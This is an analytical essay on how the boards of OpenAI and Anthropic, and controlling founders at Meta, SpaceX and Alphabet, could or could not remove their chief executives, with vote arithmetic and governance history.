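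The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, which would have given OpenAI new leaders. Sutskever testified that, of the other directors, Toner had seemed the most supportive of the idea. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Toner replied that she had not arranged the call with Anthropic and disagreed that the others had favoured a merger. Both describe the talks as taking place after the dismissal, and a board with a settled succession plan would not have needed them.

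The best-supported explanations for the reversal are Microsoft's offer and the directors' lack of preparation. Messages from the time document the offer, and WilmerHale and Toner both report that the directors gave almost no warning of their plans. Loyalty to Altman explains the first resignations well, but not the later signatures of his critics. Equity probably mattered to many people, mostly because it made them afraid of being left behind. The evidence for fear of retaliation is the weakest.

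A fuller explanation might have changed some minds. If the directors had published the screenshots on Friday, employees who doubted Altman would have had evidence to cite. But publishing them would also have exposed Murati and Sutskever, who had trusted the directors with the evidence, and Brockman would surely have left anyway. The directors could have prepared better without publishing anything, by making sure that the interim chief executive would defend the decision to the staff.

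### What a dismissal costs when people can follow

Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still had a legal majority after Sutskever changed sides, and could have outvoted him to keep Shear as chief executive. Sutskever later testified that he had signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed, and the other three directors faced the same risk.

The directors' duty to OpenAI's mission further weakened their position. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, much the same people would have built much the same technology without a nonprofit board overseeing them. Even a director who was sure that Altman was unfit to lead OpenAI might have thought this more dangerous than reinstating him. The settlement at least replaced him on the board, led to an inquiry, and kept the researchers under a board with a duty to the public. Toner said that the staff had heard of only two options: Altman's immediate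 return with a board of his choosing, or the destruction of the company. She said that neither happened.

A board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive is therefore of little use if the company's staff and funders can leave when she does. At the pump company, only the bank withdrew, by calling in its loan. At OpenAI the staff could leave too, and the company could not have used contracts to stop them from joining a competitor, because California law voids most such agreements.

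Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model can be extended to cover employees who would leave with the chief executive. In the earlier invented example, the company stood to lose $60 million a year if its chief executive left. If 200 engineers would leave with her, and each would cost $1 million to replace, the first year's loss rises to $260 million, even though she is no better at her job. A director who distrusts her enough to accept a $60 million loss may not accept one of $260 million.

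The size of that loss depends partly on whether the board first agrees on a successor, reassures important staff, and finds out what the largest investor would do. But anyone the directors consult might warn the chief executive, so the more a board distrusts its chief executive, the harder these preparations are to make.

### A supermarket with the same problem

Staff can force a chief executive's return even if they hold no equity and have no rich company offering to hire them. In June 2014 the directors of Market Basket, a family-owned supermarket chain in New England, dismissed its chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, during a long family feud. Warehouse workers and drivers stopped deliveries, employees held large rallies, and many customers shopped elsewhere. In late August Demoulas agreed to pay more than $1.5 billion for the shares of the relatives who controlled the board, and he returned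 to running the company.

Market Basket's workers had no tender offer to protect, and nobody had promised to match their wages. Loyalty and anger at the directors were evidently enough to make them revolt, which makes it more plausible that many of OpenAI's staff also meant what they signed. But the Market Basket revolt lasted about nine weeks and ended only when Demoulas bought a majority of the shares. OpenAI's staff had well-paid jobs waiting elsewhere and won in days, even though nobody could buy out the directors.

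Directors can still dismiss a chief executive whose staff have rescued him once, but they know how much harm another attempt might do. Market Basket's directors dismissed Demoulas again in 2025.

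## Could OpenAI's board remove its chief executive today?

In 2023 OpenAI had one board, which could dismiss Sam Altman by a simple majority. It now has two boards with mostly the same members, and the one that can dismiss him reportedly needs a two-thirds vote to do it.

### Who appoints whom

OpenAI changed its structure to raise money. A $6.6 billion investment in late 2024 would have become debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company in which investors could own shares, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. That December, OpenAI proposed having a public benefit corporation run the business while the nonprofit ran charitable projects. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, pressed for changes, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would stay in control.

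A large shareholding would not have secured that control for long, because OpenAI could dilute it by issuing more shares. In Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*, the law professor Michael Dorff described a more stable method, a special class of shares with the right to elect a majority of the directors. In October 2025 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received Class N shares in the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. The arrangement goes further than the one Dorff described, because under the memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), only the Foundation's board can appoint any of the PBC's directors. It can also remove those directors, who oversee the chief executive. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same powers among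 the commitments Delaware obtained before agreeing not to object.

The Class N shares also let the Foundation veto some of the PBC's decisions. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell important assets, issue more Class N shares or, with some exceptions, create other shares that can vote for directors. The Foundation keeps these powers as long as it holds the shares, and only its own board can give them up.

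Jill Horwitz, another law professor, asked in the Engadget article whether the board would be self-perpetuating. Under the nonprofit's 2016 bylaws, a majority of its directors could add or remove directors, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. If that rule still applies, the Foundation's directors choose their own successors as well as the PBC's board.

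Investors have one way to intervene, which is to vote out directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of lawyers and campaigners who opposed the restructuring, explains that the PBC's shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation began with 26% of the ordinary shares. If it voted all of them against a removal, the investors would need about 90% of the remaining shares to succeed. They could then remove three of the PBC's nine directors in that time, and the Foundation would choose the replacements. Investors would therefore find it hard to protect Altman from a hostile board by voting, although Microsoft protected him in 2023 without a vote.

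### The two-thirds rule

The evidence for the two-thirds rule comes from *Musk v. Altman*, in which David Schizer, a Columbia law professor, testified as an expert for Musk. *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (Shopifreaks, 2026), an e-commerce newsletter article, reports that he analysed the bylaws OpenAI adopted in October 2025 and found that two thirds of the PBC's nonemployee directors must agree to dismiss the chief executive. This is a secondhand account of evidence from one side's expert, so its details need some caution.

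The newsletter reports that Altman would have needed only two allies to keep his job when the PBC had seven voting directors, which does not fit the rule. As an employee, Altman could not vote on his own removal. That left six voters, and two thirds of them, or four, had to agree to remove him, so he needed three allies. Two would have been enough if he could vote, because removal would then have taken five votes and his opponents would have had only four.

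The discrepancy no longer affects the result, because the PBC's board grew to nine in July 2026. Altman is the only employee on it, which leaves eight nonemployee directors. Two thirds of eight is 5.33, so six must agree to dismiss him and three can block the dismissal. If all nine could vote, dismissal would also take six votes, and Altman would still need three allies to block it. Under a simple majority of the whole board, five votes would be enough to dismiss him.

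Rounding also makes it harder for the larger board to dismiss the chief executive. When there were six nonemployee directors, four votes were enough. Now there are eight, and it takes six. If the original six split four to two in favor of dismissal, both new directors would have to vote for it too.

Requiring a two-thirds board vote to remove the chief executive is a clear departure from usual practice, because boards normally decide by simple majority. Shopifreaks compares the rule with practice at S&P 500 companies, only about a third of which still used supermajority rules in 2024. That comparison is weak because those companies' rules usually govern shareholders' votes on mergers or bylaw changes.

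Yet the rule would not have saved Altman in 2023, because all three nonemployee directors voted to dismiss him. And no voting rule could have stopped his staff and Microsoft from forcing the board to take him back.

### Going round the rule

Altman's opponents could also use the Foundation's powers. Its board can't dismiss the PBC's chief executive directly, which the nonprofit's board could do in 2023, but it can remove PBC directors who refuse to dismiss him. The California memorandum doesn't require a special majority to remove directors, and Not For Private Gain describes removal simply as a board vote. The limit on removing more than one third of the board in twelve months applies to other shareholders, not to the Foundation.

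The Foundation has eleven directors, counting the ten whom Not For Private Gain (2026) listed in early September and Paul Christiano, who joined that month. If an ordinary majority is enough, six directors could change the PBC's board. Nine of the eleven, including Altman, also sit on the PBC's board. The other two are Christiano and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

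Suppose the eight nonemployee directors of the PBC split four against four over dismissing Altman. The motion fails because it needs six votes. The four who favour dismissal then call a meeting of the Foundation's board, where Kolter and Christiano join them in a six-to-five vote to remove two of Altman's supporters from the PBC's board. Four of the six remaining nonemployee directors now favour dismissal, which is exactly the two thirds required. If the bylaw counts empty seats, the Foundation can fill the two seats with people who would vote to dismiss him.

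This route needs the support of only four of the eight, but it takes longer. Altman also sits on the Foundation's board, so the directors could not act there by unanimous written consent without him, and calling a meeting would alert him to their plans. They would then need another vote at the PBC. In 2023 his supporters reversed a completed dismissal in five days, and with this route they could start organising before he was dismissed. The directors removed from the PBC's board would also still sit on the Foundation's board.

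The Foundation could not order the PBC to repeal the two-thirds rule either, at least under the powers in the memorandum. It could block certain changes to the company's rules but could not write new ones alone. Its power to choose the directors matters much more.

### The same people on both boards

The nonprofit Foundation legally controls the PBC, and Virginia Business quotes Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, as saying that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit". In practice, every PBC director also sits on the Foundation's board, where they hold nine of the eleven seats, so they can outvote the only two Foundation directors who aren't on the company's board.

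OpenAI put the same people on both boards to avoid fragmented governance, according to Neowin. A separate Foundation board would know less about the business and might fight with the PBC's board over who was in charge. But Not For Private Gain argued that if most directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to replace them means very little and mainly protects them from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

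Many of the directors also have business dealings with OpenAI or its industry. The table below lists who can vote under the reported rule, and the ties that Not For Private Gain identified.

| Director | Vote on dismissing Altman at the PBC | Commercial ties |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Yes | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer |
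| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Yes | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Yes | Runs BNY, an OpenAI customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman | Yes | None listed |
| Sam Altman | No | Investments in companies that supply or work with OpenAI |
| Zico Kolter | No, Foundation only | None listed |
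| Paul Christiano | No, Foundation only | Joined after the list appeared |

If Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman wanted to dismiss Altman, they would need three of the five outside directors with commercial ties. With Kolter and Christiano, they would have five votes on the Foundation's board, one short of a majority. So either route requires the vote of at least one director who has business with OpenAI or its industry.

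Some of these ties are more likely than others to affect a director's judgment. BNY, an old and very large bank, could buy its AI elsewhere, and Vince's career does not depend on Altman's goodwill. Sierra builds its products on models like OpenAI's, so Taylor has more reason to care about OpenAI's prices and plans. A customer may want to remove a chief executive who makes the company unreliable, but could also be reluctant to do so because it has much to lose from turmoil like that after the last dismissal.

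The California memorandum requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, meaning they are not employees and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The PBC's own board decides which relationships count. A stock exchange's test might also miss such relationships. If a director worked at a bank with $20 billion in revenue, the bank's payments to OpenAI would have to exceed $400 million a year for the director to fail the NYSE's 2% test. The memorandum also provides for independent audit, pay and nominations committees, but in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that they existed or of who sat on them.

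Most directors on both boards joined after Altman became chief executive. This share, called co-option, is 7 of 9 directors (0.78) at the PBC and 9 of 11 (0.82) at the Foundation, without counting Altman as co-opted. D'Angelo joined in 2018, before Altman became chief executive, and every other outside director of the PBC joined in the settlement that reinstated Altman or later. These figures do not show that Altman chose the directors. Taylor, for instance, joined as part of a compromise with the directors who had dismissed Altman. But nobody joined this board when Altman's position was weak. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, a chief executive whose departure would badly hurt the company can bargain for friendlier directors, and after November 2023 it was clear how much losing Altman could hurt OpenAI.

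### Two duties and a very large shareholding

The nine directors who sit on both boards must serve the mission when acting for the Foundation. As PBC directors, they must usually balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and others, but the memorandum requires them to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues.

It is unclear which duty would apply to a vote on the chief executive. If Altman concealed a failed safety test, the directors could plausibly treat his dismissal as a safety issue and ignore any loss to shareholders. If he wasted $20 billion on data centres, they would have to weigh any such loss. The 2023 complaint about his honesty with the board could have been treated as a safety issue or a business one. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it defines safety and security issues, according to Not For Private Gain.

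The memorandum requires annual training for directors with both roles, to remind them that their duties are to the mission and not to private interests. The PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training.

Even a director who cares only about the mission has a financial reason to hesitate before removing Altman. Not For Private Gain estimated that the Foundation's shares were worth about $190 billion, based on OpenAI's valuation in March 2026. If Altman's dismissal cut the company's value by a tenth, the Foundation would have $19 billion less to spend on medical research or on making AI safer. In March 2026, the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. According to OpenAI, the Foundation will also receive significant additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

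Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals did. But she told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that with so many directors on both boards, "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

### New directors and old promises

OpenAI's new appointments strengthened both sides of this arrangement. Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July 2026, when OpenAI was considering selling shares to the public as soon as 2027. Taylor said their experience would matter as OpenAI served more businesses (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). They know how to run large, closely regulated companies and have presumably dealt with many worried investors.

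Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board and the SSC in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), published that month, he put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 15% within three years, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Few new directors criticise their company so openly, which suggests that he would be willing to oppose its management. But he is only a non-voting observer on the PBC's board, so he could vote on removing Altman only indirectly, through the Foundation.

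Christiano's arrival probably met a deadline set by the attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice said that within a year of the restructuring, by 28 October 2026, the Foundation would have at least two directors who did not serve on the PBC's board, including the SSC's chair. It now has Kolter, who is the chair, and Christiano. The California memorandum says, less clearly, that at least one "current" Foundation director besides the chair will serve only there. A more natural reading is that the Foundation needed a second such director in office by the deadline. If "current" instead means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano does not qualify, and one of the earlier directors should have left the PBC's board. Christiano's role as an observer is unlikely to matter, because the memorandum gives Kolter the right to observe the PBC's meetings too.

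OpenAI also promised that the PBC would publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. The PBC had not published one by early September 2026, but Not For Private Gain expected the first soon because the restructuring had taken effect the previous October. The group wanted the report to name the directors the PBC considers independent and to explain how directors who sit on both boards handle their conflicting duties. The memorandum requires neither, so outsiders might still be unable to judge the board's independence after a report is published.

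### A rash vote or a divided board

The 2023 ouster of OpenAI's chief executive is the strongest practical argument for the present design. Experts told Fortune (2023) that OpenAI's governance was a mess, and that its directors had presided over chaos when they should have arranged an orderly transition. Witnesses at the Musk trial later blamed bad legal advice, but experts said poor governance was the more likely cause (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say*).

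Under a two-thirds rule, directors who want to dismiss the chief executive must persuade more of their colleagues. If six of the present directors agreed, staff and investors would also find it harder to reject the decision as the work of a few inexperienced people. Several directors run companies, and Nakasone used to lead the National Security Agency. They would probably know to choose a successor and speak to Microsoft before announcing a dismissal, so it would be more likely to last than the one in 2023.

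But the rule does not require the preparation that WilmerHale found missing. OpenAI could have kept the simple majority and required the board to hear the chief executive's answer, complete an inquiry and agree on an interim successor before a final vote. Those steps would have guarded against a rash decision by any number of directors. Under the reported rule, eight directors who agree can still dismiss Altman in an afternoon. Five directors cannot dismiss him, even after investigating him for six months, unless they persuade a sixth or use the Foundation to replace their colleagues.

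The columnist Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, saw little chance of another dramatic dismissal and thought the board might instead press Altman to control his spending. That pressure would still be a form of accountability, but it works best when a chief executive thinks the board might dismiss him, and Altman can keep his job with the support of three directors.

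## Can Anthropic's trust and board discipline its founders?

At OpenAI, Sam Altman can reportedly keep his job if three other directors support him. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would also need the support of three others if Anthropic's seven directors decide by simple majority and he can vote on his own dismissal. But his fellow founders can guarantee him only two, because an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), elects the other four directors.

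When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, investors and customers asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. The trust elected only one of Anthropic's five directors at that point. By the time Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the trust had the right to elect a majority, so the directors it elects could now dismiss Amodei, though it is less clear that the dismissal would last.

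### Who elects the seven directors

The holders of two special shares decide who sits on the board. The trust holds the only Class T share, which generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the listing. The founders hold the only Class F share through Founder LLC. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of the other three directors. Neither share gives its holder any claim on profits.

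Each founder, including Amodei, has one vote in Founder LLC, so any four of the seven can direct the whole 50.1%, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If Amodei fell out with the others, four of them could use that share to vote him off the board, although that would not end his job as chief executive.

Holders of ordinary Class A shares divide the other 49.9% of the votes among themselves, however many shares they own (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders also own Class A shares, so they have more than 50.1% of the votes in total. Amazon, Google and other business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which normally carry no votes. Employees other than the co-founders get Class E shares, which have no economic rights and vote only on certain matters.

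If the founders fail to reach a majority, for instance because one has left and the other six split three against three, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. If 60% of the Class A votes go to a candidate, 60% of the Class F votes do too, so ordinary shareholders in effect decide the election.

The founders' share was a late addition. In The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer compared seven drafts of the prospectus and found no such share in the first. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve the change, which would give its founders control similar to that held by the founders of the software company Palantir. The amendment of 10 November, which set the price range, kept both the founders' 50.1% and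 the trust's board majority, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

### How the directors could dismiss Amodei

In December 2023 an Anthropic spokesperson said that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President", according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The trustees still cannot do so directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They can only choose directors, who can then dismiss the CEO.

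Suppose Amodei tells the board that a new model passed a safety test, and the board later learns that it failed. Three of the four directors chosen by the trust want to dismiss him, but the fourth thinks a reprimand is enough. If the fourth votes with Amodei, his sister Daniela and the other director elected by the founders, the motion fails by four votes to three.

The three directors can then go to the trustees, who can remove the fourth director and elect a replacement. The trust has five seats, and one was empty when Anthropic published its prospectus. If the trustees decide by simple majority, three of the four sitting trustees can do this. The new director then votes for dismissal, and the motion passes four to three.

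The trustees could not order this result, because a director they elect owes duties to Anthropic and has to judge the evidence independently. Amodei would also have some warning, because as a director he would hear about the first vote at once. He could start rallying support while the trustees looked for a replacement.

Business Standard reported that one of the board's seven seats was vacant in September. If one of the trust's seats were empty during a crisis, its three remaining directors could only tie with the founders' three, and a tied motion fails.

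Amodei's supporters could not use the Class F share to reverse a dismissal directly, because the share carries no vote on the trust's four directors. But four founders could keep him in his board seat, where he and his sister could help judge his successor.

The founders could also leave together. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* describes a group that quit OpenAI in 2020 and has stayed united since. If they went to a competitor, many of Anthropic's researchers might follow. Google and Amazon have almost no votes at Anthropic, but they could offer the founders jobs. Microsoft's job offer to Sam Altman mattered more than any vote in OpenAI's 2023 dispute, even though Microsoft had no votes there.

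Anthropic has more money to survive such a crisis than most companies. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, according to The Legal 500. But it had also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Observer. A board that dismissed Amodei would have to quickly convince suppliers and investors that his successor could pay for these commitments.

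### Can the founders override the trust?

The founders could protect Amodei more permanently by taking away the trust's powers. Under Delaware's ordinary rules, the board must first vote to propose a charter amendment, and a class of shares can usually block a change that harms its own rights. The trust's directors could therefore refuse to propose an amendment removing those powers, and the trustees could refuse to accept it.

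But Anthropic designed the trust with a way round these protections. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, noted that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and complained that the details were unclear. In June 2026, just after Anthropic had filed confidentially to list its shares, a paper described by Fortune (2026) argued that Anthropic's structure was better than OpenAI's, but that a supermajority of investors could end the trust's role.

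The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarizing the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), writes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, but he doesn't give the majority they would need. The prospectus's cover is consistent with his claim but doesn't prove it, because the "limited matters" on which employees vote could include the trust's powers. Business Standard had earlier reported that employees' shares would break ties on some issues. KSL reported that Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share to disappear one day, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

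The size of the required majority greatly affects how much outside support the founders would need to override the trust. Suppose they own 15% of the Class A shares, an invented figure that would give them 57.6% of the general votes in total. If an override took two thirds of the general votes, they would need a little over a fifth of the remaining votes. If it took 85%, they would need nearly two thirds of them.

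Under any such rule, investors cannot override the trust without the founders, because investors have less than half the votes. The Class F share therefore better protects the trustees from investors. It also brings the founders, whom the trustees are supposed to oversee, much closer to being able to override the trust.

If the employees must agree separately, they are a check on the founders, but probably a weak one in a dispute over Amodei's job. They work for the founders, and when OpenAI's board fired Altman, nearly all of the company's staff took his side within days. OpenAI's staff could only threaten to leave, but if Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's staff could help overrule the trust without giving up their jobs.

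Stokel-Walker thinks the structure would be very difficult to change, because several parties would have to agree. Needing their agreement would protect the trust well if founders and staff disagreed with each other, but much less if both wanted a dismissed chief executive back.

### How independent are the trustees?

The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that their involvement might help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called choosing five people for such an important job "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

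Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* sets out the original design, under which trustees serve for one year and elect their own successors. The founders' influence over appointments should therefore fade, and of the first five trustees only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remains. But short terms can also make a trustee cautious, because one who wants to confront Amodei when the others do not will soon need their votes to stay.

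The trustees' one clear advantage over OpenAI's directors is that they are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation would have less to spend if OpenAI's shares fell, but the LTBT would lose nothing if Anthropic's did, because its own share has no economic rights. This independence would be worth less if Anthropic's managers set the trustees' pay or supplied their advisory staff.

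Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. The other three trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Paul Christiano, whom TheWrap listed as a trustee in 2023, has since left and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The present trustees don't need his expertise in AI safety to recognise that a chief executive has lied to his board, but they may need it if he reports the facts about a dangerous model accurately and plays down what they mean.

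The trustees' Class T share also entitles them to advance notice of certain important board decisions, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). That gives them time to object, but the notice need not include the test results behind a decision. If Amodei misled the board, the trustees would probably have to hear of it from the directors they had elected or from a worried employee.

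### The chair and the committees

Dario Amodei has more help on the board than one would expect from the trust's majority, because his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, also chairs the board. She would normally call and lead any meeting at which the directors discussed dismissing him.

She also sits on the committee that nominates directors. KSL explains that she can do so because Anthropic uses the exemption for controlled companies. The trustees make the final choice of the four Class T directors, but if they ask the committee for suggestions, she can influence whom they consider. They could avoid most of this problem by running their own search.

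Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, could counter her influence over meetings if he has the power to call one and set its agenda. Only the trustees could vote him out if he holds a Class T seat, but four founders could do so if he holds one of the other three seats.

Anthropic's audit and compensation committees consist entirely of independent directors, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so Daniela Amodei has no part in setting her brother's pay. The safety and risk committee also has no founders. Its two members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

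It is unclear how much these directors would decide about a particular model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires managers to defer to the board on such questions. The directors could still overrule Amodei, because Delaware law gives them authority over the company's business. But someone would have to bring them the question before he released the model.

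### Protection from investors also protects managers

Anthropic defends this structure by arguing that directors usually have strong reasons to care about profit, because shareholders elect them and can remove or sue them, and companies often pay them in shares. Anthropic wants its own directors to be able to put its mission first. Trustees with no money at stake choose most of them, and the prospectus describes the founders, who choose the rest, as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

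If Anthropic's directors delayed a risky model by three months at a cost of $5 billion, investors who objected could not replace any of them without the founders' support, whereas investors in an ordinary company could try to replace directors at the next annual meeting. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so they have less to lose financially from a delay. Anthropic warns investors that its structure may lead to decisions against their financial interests, even in the long term.

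Founder control has not generally been bad for investors in technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The difference may arise because founders of the most promising companies are better placed to insist on extra votes, and the figures don't measure harm to people outside the company.

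The objection is that a chief executive whom investors cannot control is accountable only if somebody else can question and remove him. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that its structure could make it harder for shareholders to remove directors, and that the founders' interests might differ from those of other shareholders. The founders could change their minds about the mission and keep their votes.

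Investors sometimes press companies on safety. Meta spent years resisting shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, The Straits Times reports. Anthropic's shareholders could raise a similar complaint about rushed safety tests, but they could not win a vote on it against the founders.

Protection from investors also does not remove the pressure to keep up with competitors. In September, Amodei called for companies to improve AI more slowly. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow down alone, and it expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI helps build better AI. A founder whom investors cannot vote out may still release a model too early for fear that a competitor will release one first.

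Anthropic's structure therefore gives good reason to expect its founders to resist investors, but it relies mainly on the trust to discipline those founders. The trust may struggle to do so because it is a part-time body and the founders may be able to override its powers.

### What the trust has done so far

The trust is not publicly known to have opposed management. It has appointed directors, including Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, whose appointment Stein-Perlman noted in 2024. Stein-Perlman also objected that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic complains that at least one director chosen by the trust had no visible focus on catastrophic risks from AI.

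The trust's silence is only weak evidence that the founders have captured it. The trustees may have agreed with management so far, or may have changed its mind in private. But nobody outside Anthropic has yet seen the trustees use their power against the founders, so there is little evidence whether they would, or whether the founders would accept the result.

### When the founders' share lapses

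The Class F share has no time limit. It lapses if Founder LLC has fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, so at least five would have to leave. Business Standard reported that the remaining founders must also keep a minimum number of Anthropic shares. Lichtenberg calculated that they could give away 98% of their holdings and still keep the rights the Class F share gives them.

As founders leave, fewer people can direct the same 50.1%, assuming that Founder LLC still decides by a majority of its members.

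| Founders still in Founder LLC | Votes needed to direct the Class F share |
|---|---|
| 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |

If only three founders were left, including both Amodei siblings, the siblings could direct the share by themselves. Dario Amodei's influence over general votes could therefore grow for years before it disappeared.

Once the share lapses, Class A shareholders will elect the three directors the trust does not choose. The board will also divide into three groups of similar size, with three-year terms, according to KSL. If the three seats fell in different groups, investors would need three annual elections to replace all three directors. The trust would still elect the majority because the Class T share doesn't expire, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

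A later chief executive would then face a board majority that neither he nor the founders could outvote. But if Anthropic's charter still let a large enough majority of shareholders override the trust, investors would no longer need the founders' consent to do so, and the trustees would lose their main protection from investors.

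## What can a board do when the chief executive controls the votes or does not need the pay?

Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026, each control a majority of the votes alone, whereas at least four of Anthropic's seven founders have to agree before they can cast their controlling votes. Zuckerberg and Musk also chair the boards that are supposed to judge them. Neither lives on his salary, so a board would have little to withhold if it tried to influence him through pay.

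### How 13.5% of the shares becomes 60.8% of the votes

Before its annual meeting, a listed company sends shareholders a proxy statement that covers the board candidates, executives' pay and the largest shareholdings. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) lists 2,196.0 million Class A shares, which carry one vote each, and 342.4 million Class B shares, which carry ten. Zuckerberg controls 0.6 million Class A shares and 341.8 million Class B shares.

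share of equity = (0.6 + 341.8) ÷ (2,196.0 + 342.4) = 13.5%

share of votes = (0.6 + 10 × 341.8) ÷ (2,196.0 + 10 × 342.4) = 60.8%

If every other shareholder opposed him, he would still win by about 61% to 39%. He could sell 110 million shares, almost a third of his holding, and keep a majority of the votes, assuming the shares he sold dropped to one vote each.

Musk owns far more of his company. Barchart's *Elon Musk Owns Nearly Half of SpaceX* puts his economic stake at 48.4%. His ten-vote shares give him 82.3% of the votes, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its June listing. That figure assumed the underwriting banks would buy all the extra shares on offer to them, which they did.

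Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, also has controlling founders, but they do not run it. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold 52.7% of the votes. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) lists both as candidates for the board, along with the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and names John Hennessy as its chair.

| Company | Who controls the votes | Share of votes | If the directors wanted to dismiss the chief executive |
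|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg, the chief executive | 60.8% | They could, but he could replace them and return |
| SpaceX | Musk, the chief executive | 82.3% | He could block it |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, two of the directors | 52.7% | They could dismiss Pichai, and the founders could support or reverse the decision |

Pichai is therefore more accountable than Zuckerberg or Musk. Page and Brin sit on his board, and they have the votes to remove him, a lot of money at stake, and enough knowledge of the technology to question what he tells them. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that companies with large shareholders on the board paid their chief executives less for luck, and Page and Brin are very large shareholders. But they lose money when a profitable model is late, so they may press Pichai to release it sooner, and nobody can vote them out if they stay united.

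The founders' votes can also hide other investors' opposition. Boardroom Alpha's *Alphabet Inc (GOOGL) 2026 Annual Meeting* reports that Page received 80.9% support at the previous election. If he and Brin both voted for him, about 40% of the other votes cast went against him.

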